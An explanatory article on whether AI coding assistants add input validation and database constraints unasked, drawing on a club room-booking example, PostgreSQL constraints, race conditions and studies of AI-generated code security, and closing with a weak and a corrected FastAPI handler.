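# Using AI coding assistants to add input validation and database constraints, and how reliably they do it

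## What input validation and database constraints protect against

AI coding assistants use large language models to write software. Some work from a chat window. Others, called coding agents, read files, edit them and run commands in a loop with little supervision. Since 2025 many people have used these assistants for "vibe coding", which means describing an application in ordinary language and accepting most of the code that comes back. An application made this way in an afternoon can look finished but lack standard checks. It may accept a booking that ends before it starts, or let two accounts share one email address. Some developers worry less about this than they once did because they think the assistant adds the safeguards that a hurried developer omits.

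Most of the safeguards discussed here are input validation or database constraints. Input validation means checking data from outside a program (its type, range, format or permitted values) before using it. A database constraint is a rule stored in the database, which rejects any write that breaks the rule. "Protection" here refers to both, and to checks on what each user is allowed to do.

### A room-booking application

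Take a small web application with which the members of a club reserve its rooms. Its database has three tables. `members` holds names and email addresses, `rooms` holds each room's name and capacity, and each row of `bookings` links one member to one room, with a start, an end and a number of attendees. A developer could describe the features in a sentence: members sign up, book rooms and cancel bookings. That sentence mentions none of these eight protections:

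1. Required fields and types: every booking has a member, a room, a start, an end and an attendee count, and the count is a number.
2. End after start: a booking cannot finish before it begins.
3. Unique member email: no two members share an address.
4. The room exists: nobody can book room 99 in a club with six rooms.
5. No overlapping bookings of a room.
6. Members cancel only their own bookings.
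7. Attendees within the room's capacity.
8. At most five upcoming bookings per member.

Most of these follow from what a booking is, and a competent programmer would think of them without the client's help. The limit of five is this particular club's choice, so an assistant could add it unasked only by luck.

### From the browser to the database

A booking starts in the browser, where the page can check the form before sending anything. MDN's *Input validation*, a reference page for web developers, lists HTML attributes for these checks, including `type`, `min`, `max` and `pattern`. If the form fails a check, the browser does not submit it and immediately shows the member a message. These checks provide no security, because anyone can write a request by hand and send it straight to the server. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that an application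 that relies on the browser for protection may accept malformed input as trusted data.

The request next reaches the API, the part of the server program that receives requests and acts on them. MDN distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks the format (the attendee count is a number), from semantic validation, which checks whether the content makes sense (the number is within bounds). For semantic validity, OWASP's *C5* (2018), guidance from a software-security foundation, gives the example of a start date that must come before an end date, which is almost the same as the club's rule.

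The API can also use information that the form does not contain. It can query the database for a room's capacity. It can also use the login session to check whether the member requesting a cancellation made the booking. Input validation cannot make this check, because a request to cancel booking 17 is well formed whoever sends it. Validation is also only a partial defence against SQL injection, an attack in which the server runs submitted text as a database command. MDN describes validation as a useful first line of defence against SQL injection and recommends defences specific to the attack.

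A check in the API guards only the code that contains it. *Protecting Data Integrity of Web Applications with Database Constraints* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from Oscar, an open-source e-commerce application. Its sign-up form checked that an email address was not already in use, but the form for changing an existing user's address did not. Two or more accounts could therefore end up with the same email, and users had trouble logging in. The developers needed some time to diagnose the fault and much longer to repair the data, because they had to ask the affected users to switch to another address.

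Every write reaches the database, whatever route it takes. Aalto University's course text *Constraints and Integrity Rules* gives this as the reason to keep rules there even when the application validates its input, because a second application may write to the same tables, the code may have bugs, and a maintenance script may bypass the API. However, an API commonly connects to the database under a single account, so an ordinary table contains nothing that distinguishes one member's cancellation from another's unless the developer sets up row-level security (database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change).

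### Five basic constraints

Developers declare constraints in the schema, which also defines a database's tables, columns and types. In everyday work, they mostly use five kinds. The SQL below follows the *Constraints* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

| Constraint | Rule | In the booking application |
|---|---|---|
| `NOT NULL` | The column must hold a value | `starts_at timestamptz NOT NULL` |
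| `UNIQUE` | No two rows may hold the same value | `email text UNIQUE` |
| `PRIMARY KEY` | The column identifies each row, so it must be both unique and not null | `id integer PRIMARY KEY` |
| `FOREIGN KEY` | The value must match a row in another table | `room_id integer REFERENCES rooms (id)` |
| `CHECK` | An expression about the row must not be false | `CHECK (ends_at > starts_at)` |

These constraints and column types together cover the first four protections on the club's list. An integer column, for example, rejects the word "six". The other four protections need more than these. Whether a member may cancel a booking depends on who makes the request. The rules on overlaps, capacity and the limit of five compare a booking with other rows or tables, and PostgreSQL does not support `CHECK` constraints that refer to data outside the row being checked.

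Missing values cause trouble even within the first four. In PostgreSQL, a `CHECK` passes when its expression is true *or null*, and comparing anything with a missing value gives null. A booking with no end time therefore satisfies `CHECK (ends_at > starts_at)`. (The course text from Aalto University gets this backwards, which suggests the mistake is easy to make.) By default, `UNIQUE` also allows any number of members with no email, and a foreign key allows a booking with no `room_id`. So three of the five constraints fully enforce their rules only on columns that are also `NOT NULL`. The PostgreSQL manual recommends marking most columns that way.

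### Two sign-ups, one email address

A programmer can try to keep emails unique without changing the schema by searching for a member with the same address and inserting the new member only if the search finds nothing. This fails when two sign-ups overlap, as they might if somebody double-clicks the button, even though the code looks correct and will pass any test that one person runs by hand. The documentation of Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, shows the problem as a timeline in APIdock's *validates_uniqueness_of*. The version below uses the club's members in place of the original example.

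| Step | Sign-up A | Sign-up B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for ana@example.com and finds no row | |
| 2 | | Searches for ana@example.com and finds no row |
| 3 | Inserts a member with that address | |
| 4 | | Inserts a member with that address |

The table now has two members with the same address. This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in time. B's search result was correct at step 2 but out of date by step 4.

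With `UNIQUE` on the email column, step 4 has a different result because the database checks for a conflict as part of the insert itself. Tom Lane explained in the mailing-list thread *Transaction isolation and constraints* that when PostgreSQL receives two such inserts, the first to reach the index goes through. The other waits for the first transaction (a group of statements that takes effect as a whole or not at all) to commit or abort. If it commits, the second insert fails with an error, and if it aborts, the second proceeds, so the two inserts can never both succeed.

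Putting the search and the insert inside one transaction is not an equally good fix under most production databases' default settings. Huang and colleagues note that these settings do not isolate transactions strictly enough, so both searches can still come back empty.

How many duplicates get past a check in code depends on traffic. In *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), Bailis and colleagues studied 67 open-source Rails applications and found that validations, which are checks in code, were 13.6 times as common as transactions. They then built a test application and flooded it with simultaneous inserts. A uniqueness check in code cut the number of duplicates about tenfold, but about 700 still got through. The workload was deliberately hostile, and they concede that checks in code may be good enough for many applications, where simultaneous writes to the same value are rare. A club with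 forty members could run for years without a duplicate. That rarity also makes the fault easy to miss. Prior points out in *The Perils of Uniqueness Validations* that the check works well in development, where the programmer is the only user.

The check in code is still useful. A contributor to a Rails forum thread, *Validates_uniqueness_of doesn't really guarantee uniqueness*, observed that when a username is taken, someone nearly always took it long before the current request, not milliseconds earlier. The check can then produce a helpful message before the insert, so many applications want both the check and a database constraint.

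### Why quick projects skip them, and what it costs

Developers often skipped these measures long before AI wrote code. Huang and colleagues attribute this to deadline pressure, engineers' limited database training, and a belief that the application's own checks make constraints unnecessary. Developers also have little incentive to add constraints, because a missing one doesn't show in a demonstration, where everyone enters sensible data. Vibe coding probably weakens that incentive further. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, names speed among the main motives and describes a habit of "run-and-see validation", in which people assume code is correct if it works when they run it, which it can do without any protections.

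This matters because some vibe-coded software goes into production. Of the 110 sources that the review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) used for this question, 43 report vibe coding in production use and 56 report it in prototyping and early-stage work.

The best figures on the harm from missing constraints come from Huang and colleagues, who studied the schema history of five established web applications, including Oscar and the team-chat program Zulip. They found 143 constraints that developers had left out when they created a column and added later. Of these, 117 (82%) were added after a data problem, either because someone had reported one or because the developers were fixing or preventing a similar fault. On average, 19 months passed before the omission was discovered. Users reported 30 of the problems in detail, of which 18 involved crashes and 8 involved corrupted data.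 In one, an order with no total price crashed the administrators' dashboard of the shop software Saleor, and three developers spent nine days finding the bug that had saved the order that way. A `NOT NULL` constraint on the total price column would have caused an error when the bug tried to save the order, while the cause was still easy to trace.

Those 30 problems also suggest that checks in code are not always enough. In 22 of them, the code had no check either. In four, it checked some routes to the data but not others. In the remaining four, it had every check and bad data still got in, apparently through races like the one above. The mechanism should carry over to a club's booking page, but the percentages may not, because all five applications used the same Python framework and people wrote them over many years.

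The evidence on AI-written software concerns security more than data quality. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications with at least 90% of their code written by Claude Code (a coding agent from Anthropic) or Lovable (a platform that builds applications from descriptions). They picked 200 at random from those with a public deployment, audited them with AI agents and confirmed the findings by hand. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the 200 applications, and about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were rated critical or high in severity. The vulnerabilities were concentrated in injection, faulty authentication and broken access control, the category that includes a missing check on cancellations. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large volume of customer information through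 broken access control. The 91% figure does not show that people would have done better by hand, but it suggests that assistants do not reliably fill in what their users leave out.

### Present, correct, consistent

An assistant can add validation and still leave the application unprotected, so it helps to ask three questions about any protection.

Is it present? Somebody can usually settle this by reading the code and the schema.

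A check or constraint can be present but incorrect, as the search-then-insert routine for emails is. Another example is a `UNIQUE` constraint on the combination of room and start time that is meant to prevent double bookings. It stops two bookings of the same room that both start at 14:00, but allows one from 14:00 to 15:00 alongside another from 14:30 to 15:30.

An assistant may add checks inconsistently. It may write a check today and omit it when someone makes the same request tomorrow, or it may protect the sign-up form but not the profile page, as Oscar's human developers did.

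The answers can differ sharply, as they did in a small experiment in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026). Kalumin and Deshpande took six rules that a database schema did not enforce, including a limit of five students per adviser, which is the same kind of rule as the club's limit of five bookings. For each rule, they described one specific change to the data and had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each write SQL for it five times. When the prompt did not mention the rules, none of the 60 responses contained any check.

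When the prompt spelled out all six rules, 55 of 60 answers included some check, four had none, and one was empty. Many of these checks had flaws, though. In 40 answers, the SQL attached a condition to the write, so a forbidden change altered no rows and raised no error. In the booking application, a member could then see "Booked" on the screen when the table held no booking. The other 15 ran a check first and raised an error if it failed. This is better for the user, but it allows the same race as the email search unless the code also takes suitable locks. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's general remedy for such races, strict isolation with retries.

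The answers were also inconsistent. For the adviser limit, one answer locked the adviser's row before counting students, which works only if all other code that writes this data takes the same lock. Another was a plain update without that lock. Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that such rules belong in the database, where they hold regardless of the quality of each new piece of code. Their experiment was narrow because they asked for single statements and supplied nearly every value. A model that designs a whole application, including the schema, has more places where it could add or omit protections.

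## What assistants add when asked only for features

Kalumin and Deshpande's models wrote no checks into single SQL statements unless the prompt spelled out the rules. An assistant that builds a whole feature has more opportunities to add protections, and some developers find that it adds them. Queen Raae Codes' *Preventing sneaky whitespace-only comments that AI let pass in Supabase* (2025) is a developer's account of adding a comment feature to a feedback application with Anthropic's Claude in the code editor Cursor. The application stored its data in Supabase, a hosted database service built on PostgreSQL.

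Claude wrote the SQL for the new table, and nothing in the post suggests that the developer had asked for protections. Claude still included a primary key, `NOT NULL` on the comment's text, a foreign key to the feedback item, and an access policy that let users post only under their own identity. It also wrote a check for blank comments, but the check ran only in the browser. The developer later noticed that anyone could call Supabase's API directly and store a comment made entirely of spaces, which would pass the `NOT NULL` constraint. A `CHECK` constraint on the trimmed text fixed this.

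For this one feature in May 2025, Claude added the constraints that almost any such table would have and one access rule, but no database rule for what counts as a comment. To find out how often assistants do this, researchers give many models the same tasks without mentioning security and then examine the code.

### Models compared with Stack Overflow

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, gave 31 programming tasks to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tasks included storing passwords, querying a database and accepting file uploads, and the prompts read like ordinary requests. Rashidi compared the resulting 411 code samples with 117 that a developer might otherwise have copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

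For each task, Rashidi listed safe and unsafe practices and searched the code for text patterns that indicate them. A sample's score is the share of safe practices it contains minus the share of unsafe ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers 0.12. The models' results varied widely between practices. The counts below come from the Python versions of the tasks, and the URL scheme count is an estimate from that task's overall score.

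| Practice | Model samples | Stack Overflow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes passwords with a strong algorithm | 15 of 15 | 1 of 6 |
| Binds user input to a database query as a parameter | 13 of 14 | 4 of 8 |
| Checks whether a login token has expired | 15 of 17 | 2 of 8 |
| Escapes user input before showing it on a web page | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| Validates input to a shell command | 3 of 12 | 0 of 7 |
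| Checks a URL's scheme (such as `https` or `file`) before fetching it | about 3 of 12 | 0 of 2 |
| Validates the address to which a login service returns the user | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| Unsafe: passes user input to the system's shell | 5 of 12 | 1 of 7 |
| Unsafe: writes the session key into the code | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

In the first four rows, a standard library or template provides most of the protection. Binding a parameter, for example, means sending the member's input to the database separately from the SQL, so that the database cannot run it as a command. The models did much worse on the next three rows, where the protections require the programmer to think of a misuse that the request does not mention. The 26 JavaScript and Go samples for the login task also omitted the check on the return address.

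The models sometimes omitted validation even when they had the relevant knowledge. One sample included a comment that production code should validate URLs to prevent attacks, but the code fetched whatever URL the user supplied. The placeholder session keys have a different cause. Rashidi's prompts asked for a complete solution, so the models filled in a value that a Stack Overflow answer would often leave to the reader.

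What an assistant adds unasked may also depend partly on the programming language. A limit on upload size appeared in 2 of 15 Python samples, 3 of 14 JavaScript samples and all 12 Go samples. Rashidi attributes Go's generally higher scores to a standard library that steers programmers towards safer defaults.

These figures have serious limits. A text pattern can show that a protection is present but not that it is correct. The Stack Overflow answers are easy to outperform, because many are old and most are fragments that assume other code around them (they average 552 characters, against 1,801 for the models' answers). Ten of the 31 tasks had no Stack Overflow answers. The study also left out the closed commercial models that many developers use. The results suggest that asking a model is often safer than copying an old answer, but they don't establish that the model's code is safe.

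### Earlier comparisons with human code

Two earlier studies compared models' code with human code from established projects or popular repositories, and both found that the models left out checks. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong, Yao and Neamtiu, 2024) compared 220 C programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human versions of the same programs. In one pair of programs that created a graph of a given size, the human version stopped if the size was negative or the memory allocation failed, but GPT-4o's version checked for neither. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, found 128 issues in the model's code and 116 in the human code. The largest difference was in memory requests of unchecked size, with 81 in the model's code and 61 in the human code.

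Chong and colleagues also used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it. They report 451 distinct crashes in GPT-4o's code and 364 in the human code, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4o's total includes crashes from three of the 15 programs whose human versions had bugs that made them impossible to fuzz. On the other 12, GPT-4o's code had fewer crashes (334 against 364) but more hangs (11 against 6). The evidence that defences are missing comes more from the static analysis and the code itself than from the fuzzing.

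Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, asked four small open models to write 230 Java methods from real projects. They compared the conditions in the generated code, such as the tests inside `if` and `while` statements, with those in the project's own code. They rated an average of 43.1% of the model samples as less robust than the human version, 42.9% as equally robust and 14.1% as more robust.

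Their index is cruder than these labels suggest. It adds the conditions that both versions share to any extra conditions in the model's version, divides the total by the number of conditions in the human version, and subtracts one. With the weights they chose, this simplifies to:

(conditions in the model's code ÷ conditions in the human code) − 1

An irrelevant condition can make up for a missing check in the score. The manual review, which covered 400 of the lower-scoring samples, is better evidence. About 90% of the faults in those samples were missing conditional checks, most often null checks, and about 70% were on the first line, where a method would normally check its inputs.

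The models came close to writing many of these checks. A language model ranks possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) before choosing one, and where a check was missing, `if` ranked second or third in 69% of cases. All four models were tiny by current standards. Larger size seemed to help, as 33.9% of samples from the larger Qwen model were less robust than the human code, compared with 45.8% from the smaller one.

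Not every comparison favored human code. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues found fewer bugs in GPT-4o's answers to Python programming puzzles than in human answers. However, they used the scanner SonarQube to measure general code quality, and puzzle solutions don't need to guard against hostile users.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

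All those models are now far behind the best. In October 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues) tested six much stronger coding agents on tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 came from public vulnerability records. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their companies' code.

For each vulnerability, the researchers started with the flawed version of the project and removed code at three scopes:

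- **Function:** the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 lines).
- **File:** every file that the official fix had changed (480 lines).
- **Repository:** a larger part of the project, or all of it if it was small (2,480 lines).

The agent being tested had to write the missing code from a specification that described only what the code should do. An AI agent drafted these specifications without seeing the fix. Another agent and five security experts then removed anything that revealed the fix or required the flawed design, so that both secure and vulnerable programs could meet the specification.

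Hidden tests graded each attempt. The functional tests checked ordinary behaviour, and the security tests attacked the running program to see whether the attack succeeded. To check the security tests, the researchers pasted the official fix into the flawed code as comments, which don't run. They dropped any task whose security tests passed this version, because those tests were matching text rather than observing behaviour. Each agent attempted each of the 450 tasks once, without internet access.

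| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

The first two columns of figures are shares of the 450 tasks, and the last is a share of the 150 vulnerabilities. Alibaba helped build the benchmark, and its model Qwen3.8-Max wrote much of the test material but ranked in the middle.

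Most of the working code was vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, and 297 of them failed the security tests.

In one attempt, Kimi-K3 tested its code carefully but missed a security flaw. The task was to rebuild part of a Java application that imports configuration files. While running 33 checks it had written, the agent found and fixed a fault in the handling of corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the importer create arbitrary Java objects, including ones that wrote files on the server. None of the agent's 33 checks used a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer parser from the same library and passed both sets of tests.

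The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 avoided a vulnerability at one or more scopes in 57 cases, but at all three scopes in only 18 (the 12% in the table). Some of this may be chance, since each agent tried each task only once. Code for larger tasks was not clearly less secure. From function to repository tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose for three models, most for GPT-5.6-Sol (from 20.0% to 30.7%), and fell for the other three. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original design, whereas an agent writing a whole module chooses its own checks.

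Different models solved different tasks. At least one of the six produced working and secure code for 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. All six succeeded on only 19 tasks, exactly one succeeded on 62, and none succeeded on 252. Wu and colleagues infer that a second model reviewing the first one's work would catch more flaws. That is plausible, but they tested the models only on writing code.

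Results also varied by type of weakness. The table below pools all six models.

| Weakness family | Example | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A file name that leads outside the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Running a user's text as a command | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Creating harmful objects from an uploaded file | 19.0% |
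| Access control | Letting one user change another's record | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Accepting values that the program should reject | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Making the server fetch an address the attacker chose | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Printing a password in a report | 0.7% |

### Why an ordinary application should do better

Every task in the benchmark involves code in which real developers had already made a security mistake. When selecting vulnerabilities from the public records, Wu and colleagues also favoured those in larger projects, with fixes that touched more files and lines. Most of the tasks therefore have little in common with an ordinary application such as a club's sign-up form, and the results don't measure how often assistants get such applications wrong.

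Experts who reviewed failed attempts found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced the original projects' public code from memory, including the vulnerability. A newly written booking application has no flawed original to reproduce, but an assistant could still copy bad practices from similar projects.

Results for SQL injection show how much the choice of task matters. In the benchmark, only 19.4% of attempts at SQL injection tasks produced code that both worked and was secure. In Rashidi's simple Python task, 13 of 14 samples used bound parameters, the standard defence, even though the models were generally weaker. The measures differ, since Rashidi searched the code for a pattern and Wu and colleagues attacked the running program. Even so, the benchmark's harder scenarios probably explain much of the gap.

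*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a far better result for Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, with a prompt that asked only for working code. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7%. About one working solution in 12 was insecure, compared with nearly three in four for Claude Fable 5 on the harder benchmark. The models differ as well as the tasks, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of difficulty.

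Even the better rate would leave many applications with a flaw, because each application has many features that could be insecure. If each of 20 features had an independent 8% chance of being insecure, about 81% of applications would have at least one insecure feature (1 − 0.92²⁰). This is only an illustration, since real flaws are not independent and some features carry no risk. But it shows how Deng and colleagues could find a vulnerability in 91% of their applications even if assistants wrote most individual features securely.

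### Newer models and the code around them

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the security of an agent's code depends heavily on the code already in the project. The study tested five models in November 2026, including the recently released Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had occurred and asked agents to write the missing code. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere mostly included the necessary safety check and one in which it mostly lacked it. The main prompt did not mention security.

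All five models, including the newer ones, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 91% to 42%.

The effect was much smaller for new web backends, which agents can write without using the existing code. Sun and colleagues found that placing insecure applications beside the new one lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points across three models, while placing secure applications there raised it by 4.4 points. That setting is closer to the club's application, but later features usually have to work with the earlier code.

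### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing local checks from unstated policies. A local check follows from the code itself, such as making sure a list is not empty before reading its first item. A policy, such as who may see a record or which files a server may read, depends on how people will use the software. They argue that agents include local checks as part of writing good code but rarely anticipate unstated policies.

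Three of their tasks illustrate this. In an image library, the code had to follow a chain of references, which was empty in some malformed images. Five of the six models handled this case safely, and Qwen3.8-Max, the one whose work the researchers describe in detail, did so without discussing the danger. In LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the code had to fetch the content at a given address, which could be a file on the server. The official fix restricted file access to one folder. None of the six models added that restriction, so a user could read the server's password file. In syft, which lists a program's components, all six included a password among the settings printed in reports because the neighbouring settings worked the same way, and none noted that the value was a password.

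Other evidence supports the distinction. The models Rashidi tested did best where a familiar library supplied the protection and worst where they had to foresee misuse, and a repair experiment in the same study showed a similar pattern. When Wu and colleagues added a reminder to write secure code, most models improved, but results for server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the worst.

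However, individual classes of weakness do not follow this division closely. SQL injection can be prevented locally with bound parameters, yet its success rate (19.4%) is about the same as for incorrect authorization (20.4%) and for tasks in which users could reach other people's records by changing an identifier (19.8%). Agents avoided code injection in only 4.9% of attempts. Much of the contrast comes from memory safety, which has the highest success rate, and from the two families with the lowest rates, which contain only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities. The memory-safety tasks are also mostly in C and C++, so the effect of the type of weakness is hard to separate from that of the language and the kind of project.

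Sun and colleagues also found that agents often left out memory-safety checks, the clearest example of local checks, when similar code nearby lacked them. This suggests that agents' use of local checks depends partly on the surrounding code, not only on what good code usually contains. When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they could often recognise a problem they had not avoided while writing.

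Assistants sometimes add security deliberately, not just as a by-product of writing good code. In another benchmark task, which didn't mention security, Claude Fable 5 chose a safe way to run a system command and explained that this would prevent injection. *SecureVibe* (2026) looked for such behaviour more systematically in working solutions by GPT 5.6 Sol. The secure solutions more often included explicit security planning (correlation 0.285), coding (0.469) and testing (0.199). The coding correlation is unsurprising, since the measure counts attempts to implement a security control. The planning correlation is more informative because planning comes before the control exists, but it is fairly weak.

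As a rough guide, an assistant is more likely to add a check unasked if code for that kind of task usually includes it or if similar code in the project already has it. It is less likely to add a check that depends on facts about the owner, the users or the server.

### What to expect for the room-booking application

None of these studies tested a booking application, so the expectations below are inferences. They assume that a developer asks a current assistant to build the whole application from the one-sentence description of its features.

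| Protection | Expected without asking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Required fields and types | Likely | These are routine parts of a schema |
| 2. End after start | Uncertain | It follows from what a booking is, but the check may exist only in the browser |
| 3. Unique member email | Likely at sign-up | It is conventional there, but code for changing an address may lack the check |
| 4. The room exists | Likely | A foreign key is the usual way to link two tables |
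| 5. No overlapping bookings | Some check is likely, but a fully correct one is doubtful | Preventing clashes is the purpose of the system, but simultaneous requests can defeat a simple check |
| 6. Members cancel only their own bookings | Uncertain | The description does not state whose bookings a member may cancel |
| 7. Attendees within capacity | Uncertain | A room's capacity hints at the rule, but booking works without the check |
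| 8. At most five upcoming bookings | Very unlikely | Only the club knows the rule |

The prediction for the first and fourth protections has the most direct support, because Claude included required columns and a foreign key in the comments table. Support for the third is weaker, since none of these studies measured how often models declare an email column unique. The eighth is the easiest to predict, because the models in Kalumin and Deshpande's study never enforced a similar limit when the prompt did not mention it.

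Cancellation is the hardest to predict. Claude's policy for the comments table shows that an assistant may write an access rule unasked, and letting members cancel only their own bookings is a common convention. But a request to cancel another member's booking by its number closely resembles the benchmark tasks in which users could reach someone else's record by changing an identifier. Agents produced working code in 98.4% of attempts at those tasks and secure code in only 19.8%. The secure rate should be higher for the club's simpler case, but a developer who tests the feature only by cancelling their own booking won't notice if the rule is missing.

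These expectations also change as the application grows. An assistant that later adds a feature for changing bookings has a good example to follow if the first version checks who owns a booking before cancelling it. The findings from Sun and colleagues suggest that the new feature is more likely to lack this check if the first version does.

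## Getting an API to reject bad input

A developer who needs a particular check should not leave it to an assistant's habits. The alternative is to decide exactly what the API will accept, one endpoint at a time. An endpoint is an address where the server accepts one kind of request. The club's most important one is `POST /bookings`, which creates a booking. The browser sends it the details as JSON, a text format for named values:

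```json
{
  "room_id": 3,
  "starts_at": "2026-12-12T14:00:00Z",
  "ends_at": "2026-12-12T15:00:00Z",
  "attendees": 6,
  "layout": "tables"
}
```

The steps below are the same whether the developer writes the code by hand or describes it to an assistant.

### Listing what the endpoint accepts

The work starts with a list of every field the request may contain. The request should not include the member making the booking, because the server can take that from the login session. To show limits on text, the list here also includes two hypothetical fields, a seating layout and an optional note to the caretaker.

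| Field | Type | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `room_id` | Whole number | The room must exist |
| `starts_at` | Date and time, with a time zone | |
| `ends_at` | Date and time, with a time zone | Later than `starts_at` |
| `attendees` | Whole number | At least 1, at most the room's capacity |
| `layout` | Text | `theatre` or `tables` |
| `note` | Text, optional | At most 300 characters |

Missing rules are easier to spot in a list than in code. No rule here stops a member from booking a room for last Tuesday, or for the next three years. If the club wants to prevent such bookings, it needs to add a rule, because neither the assistant nor the framework can determine which bookings the club allows.

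Four steps remain:

1. Reject any field that is not on the list.
2. Run every check on the server, even if the page runs some of them too.
3. Tell the sender which field was wrong and why.
4. From then on, use only the checked values.

OWASP's 16 input validation practices cover much of what an API needs to reject bad input. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) highlights several of them, including checks on the server, validation of all data from the client, and a central validation routine. A central routine would have helped in Oscar, the shop software whose sign-up form checked for duplicate emails while its profile form did not.

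### A weak handler and a corrected one

A handler is the function that runs when a request reaches an endpoint. This one uses FastAPI, a popular Python framework, and it works whenever a member fills in the form properly:

```python
@app.post("/bookings")
def create_booking(data: dict, member=Depends(current_member)):
    row = {"member_id": member.id, **data}
    return {"id": insert_booking(row), "status": "Booked"}
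```

Here `current_member` finds the logged-in member, and `insert_booking` writes each entry in `row` to the column of the same name. The handler accepts any JSON object. If the request contains a `member_id`, that value replaces the one from the session, because Python keeps the later of two entries with the same name. A member can therefore make bookings under another member's ID.

Mass assignment occurs when a request sets a field that the developer never meant to expose. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a University of Turku thesis, tested backends that GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for five common tasks, including authentication, file uploads and payments. Manual attacks exposed mass assignment and other flaws in the generated code.

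The corrected version describes the request in a model, using Pydantic, the library with which FastAPI checks data. (Both versions omit the import lines.)

```python
class BookingRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", str_strip_whitespace=True)

    room_id: int
    starts_at: AwareDatetime
    ends_at: AwareDatetime
    attendees: int = Field(ge=1)
    layout: Literal["theatre", "tables"]
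    note: str = Field(default="", max_length=300)

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def end_after_start(self):
        if self.ends_at <= self.starts_at:
            raise ValueError("A booking must end after it starts")
        return self

@app.post("/bookings", status_code=201)
def create_booking(booking: BookingRequest, member=Depends(current_member)):
    room = find_room(booking.room_id)
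    if room is None:
        raise HTTPException(422, "There is no room with that number")
    if booking.attendees > room.capacity:
        raise HTTPException(422, f"This room holds {room.capacity} people")
    row = {**booking.model_dump(), "member_id": member.id}
    return {"id": insert_booking(row)}
```

FastAPI checks the request against `BookingRequest` before `create_booking` runs. The `AwareDatetime` type requires a time zone. With Python's ordinary `datetime`, a request could give a time zone for the start and none for the end. Python can't compare a time that has a zone with one that doesn't, so the member would see a server error instead of a useful message.

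The next table shows what happens to four bad requests. It assumes that the database has column types but no constraints yet.

| Bad request | Weak handler | Corrected handler |
|---|---|---|
| `attendees` is `"six"` | 500, because the database refuses the value and the code does not handle the error | 422, `attendees` should be a valid integer |
| `ends_at` is an hour before `starts_at` | Stores the booking | 422, a booking must end after it starts |
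| An extra field, `member_id`, is 12 | Stores the booking in member 12's name | 422, extra inputs are not permitted |
| `room_id` is 99 | Stores a booking for a room that does not exist | 422, there is no room with that number |

Status 422 means that the server could read the request but not accept its content, whereas 500 means that the server itself failed. Some developers prefer 400 for bad input. The choice between 400 and 422 matters less than returning a message that identifies the problem. FastAPI's standard validation errors do this by naming the field.

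*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes a case in which the wrong status code hid the cause of an error. Claude Opus 4.5, working from a list of security requirements, wrote a login service that rejected unknown fields and answered every validation error with 401, the status for failed authentication. A functional test registered users with an email, a password and a name, then sent all three to log in. The specification listed only the email and password for login, so the service rejected the request with a 401, and the test reported that a valid login had failed.

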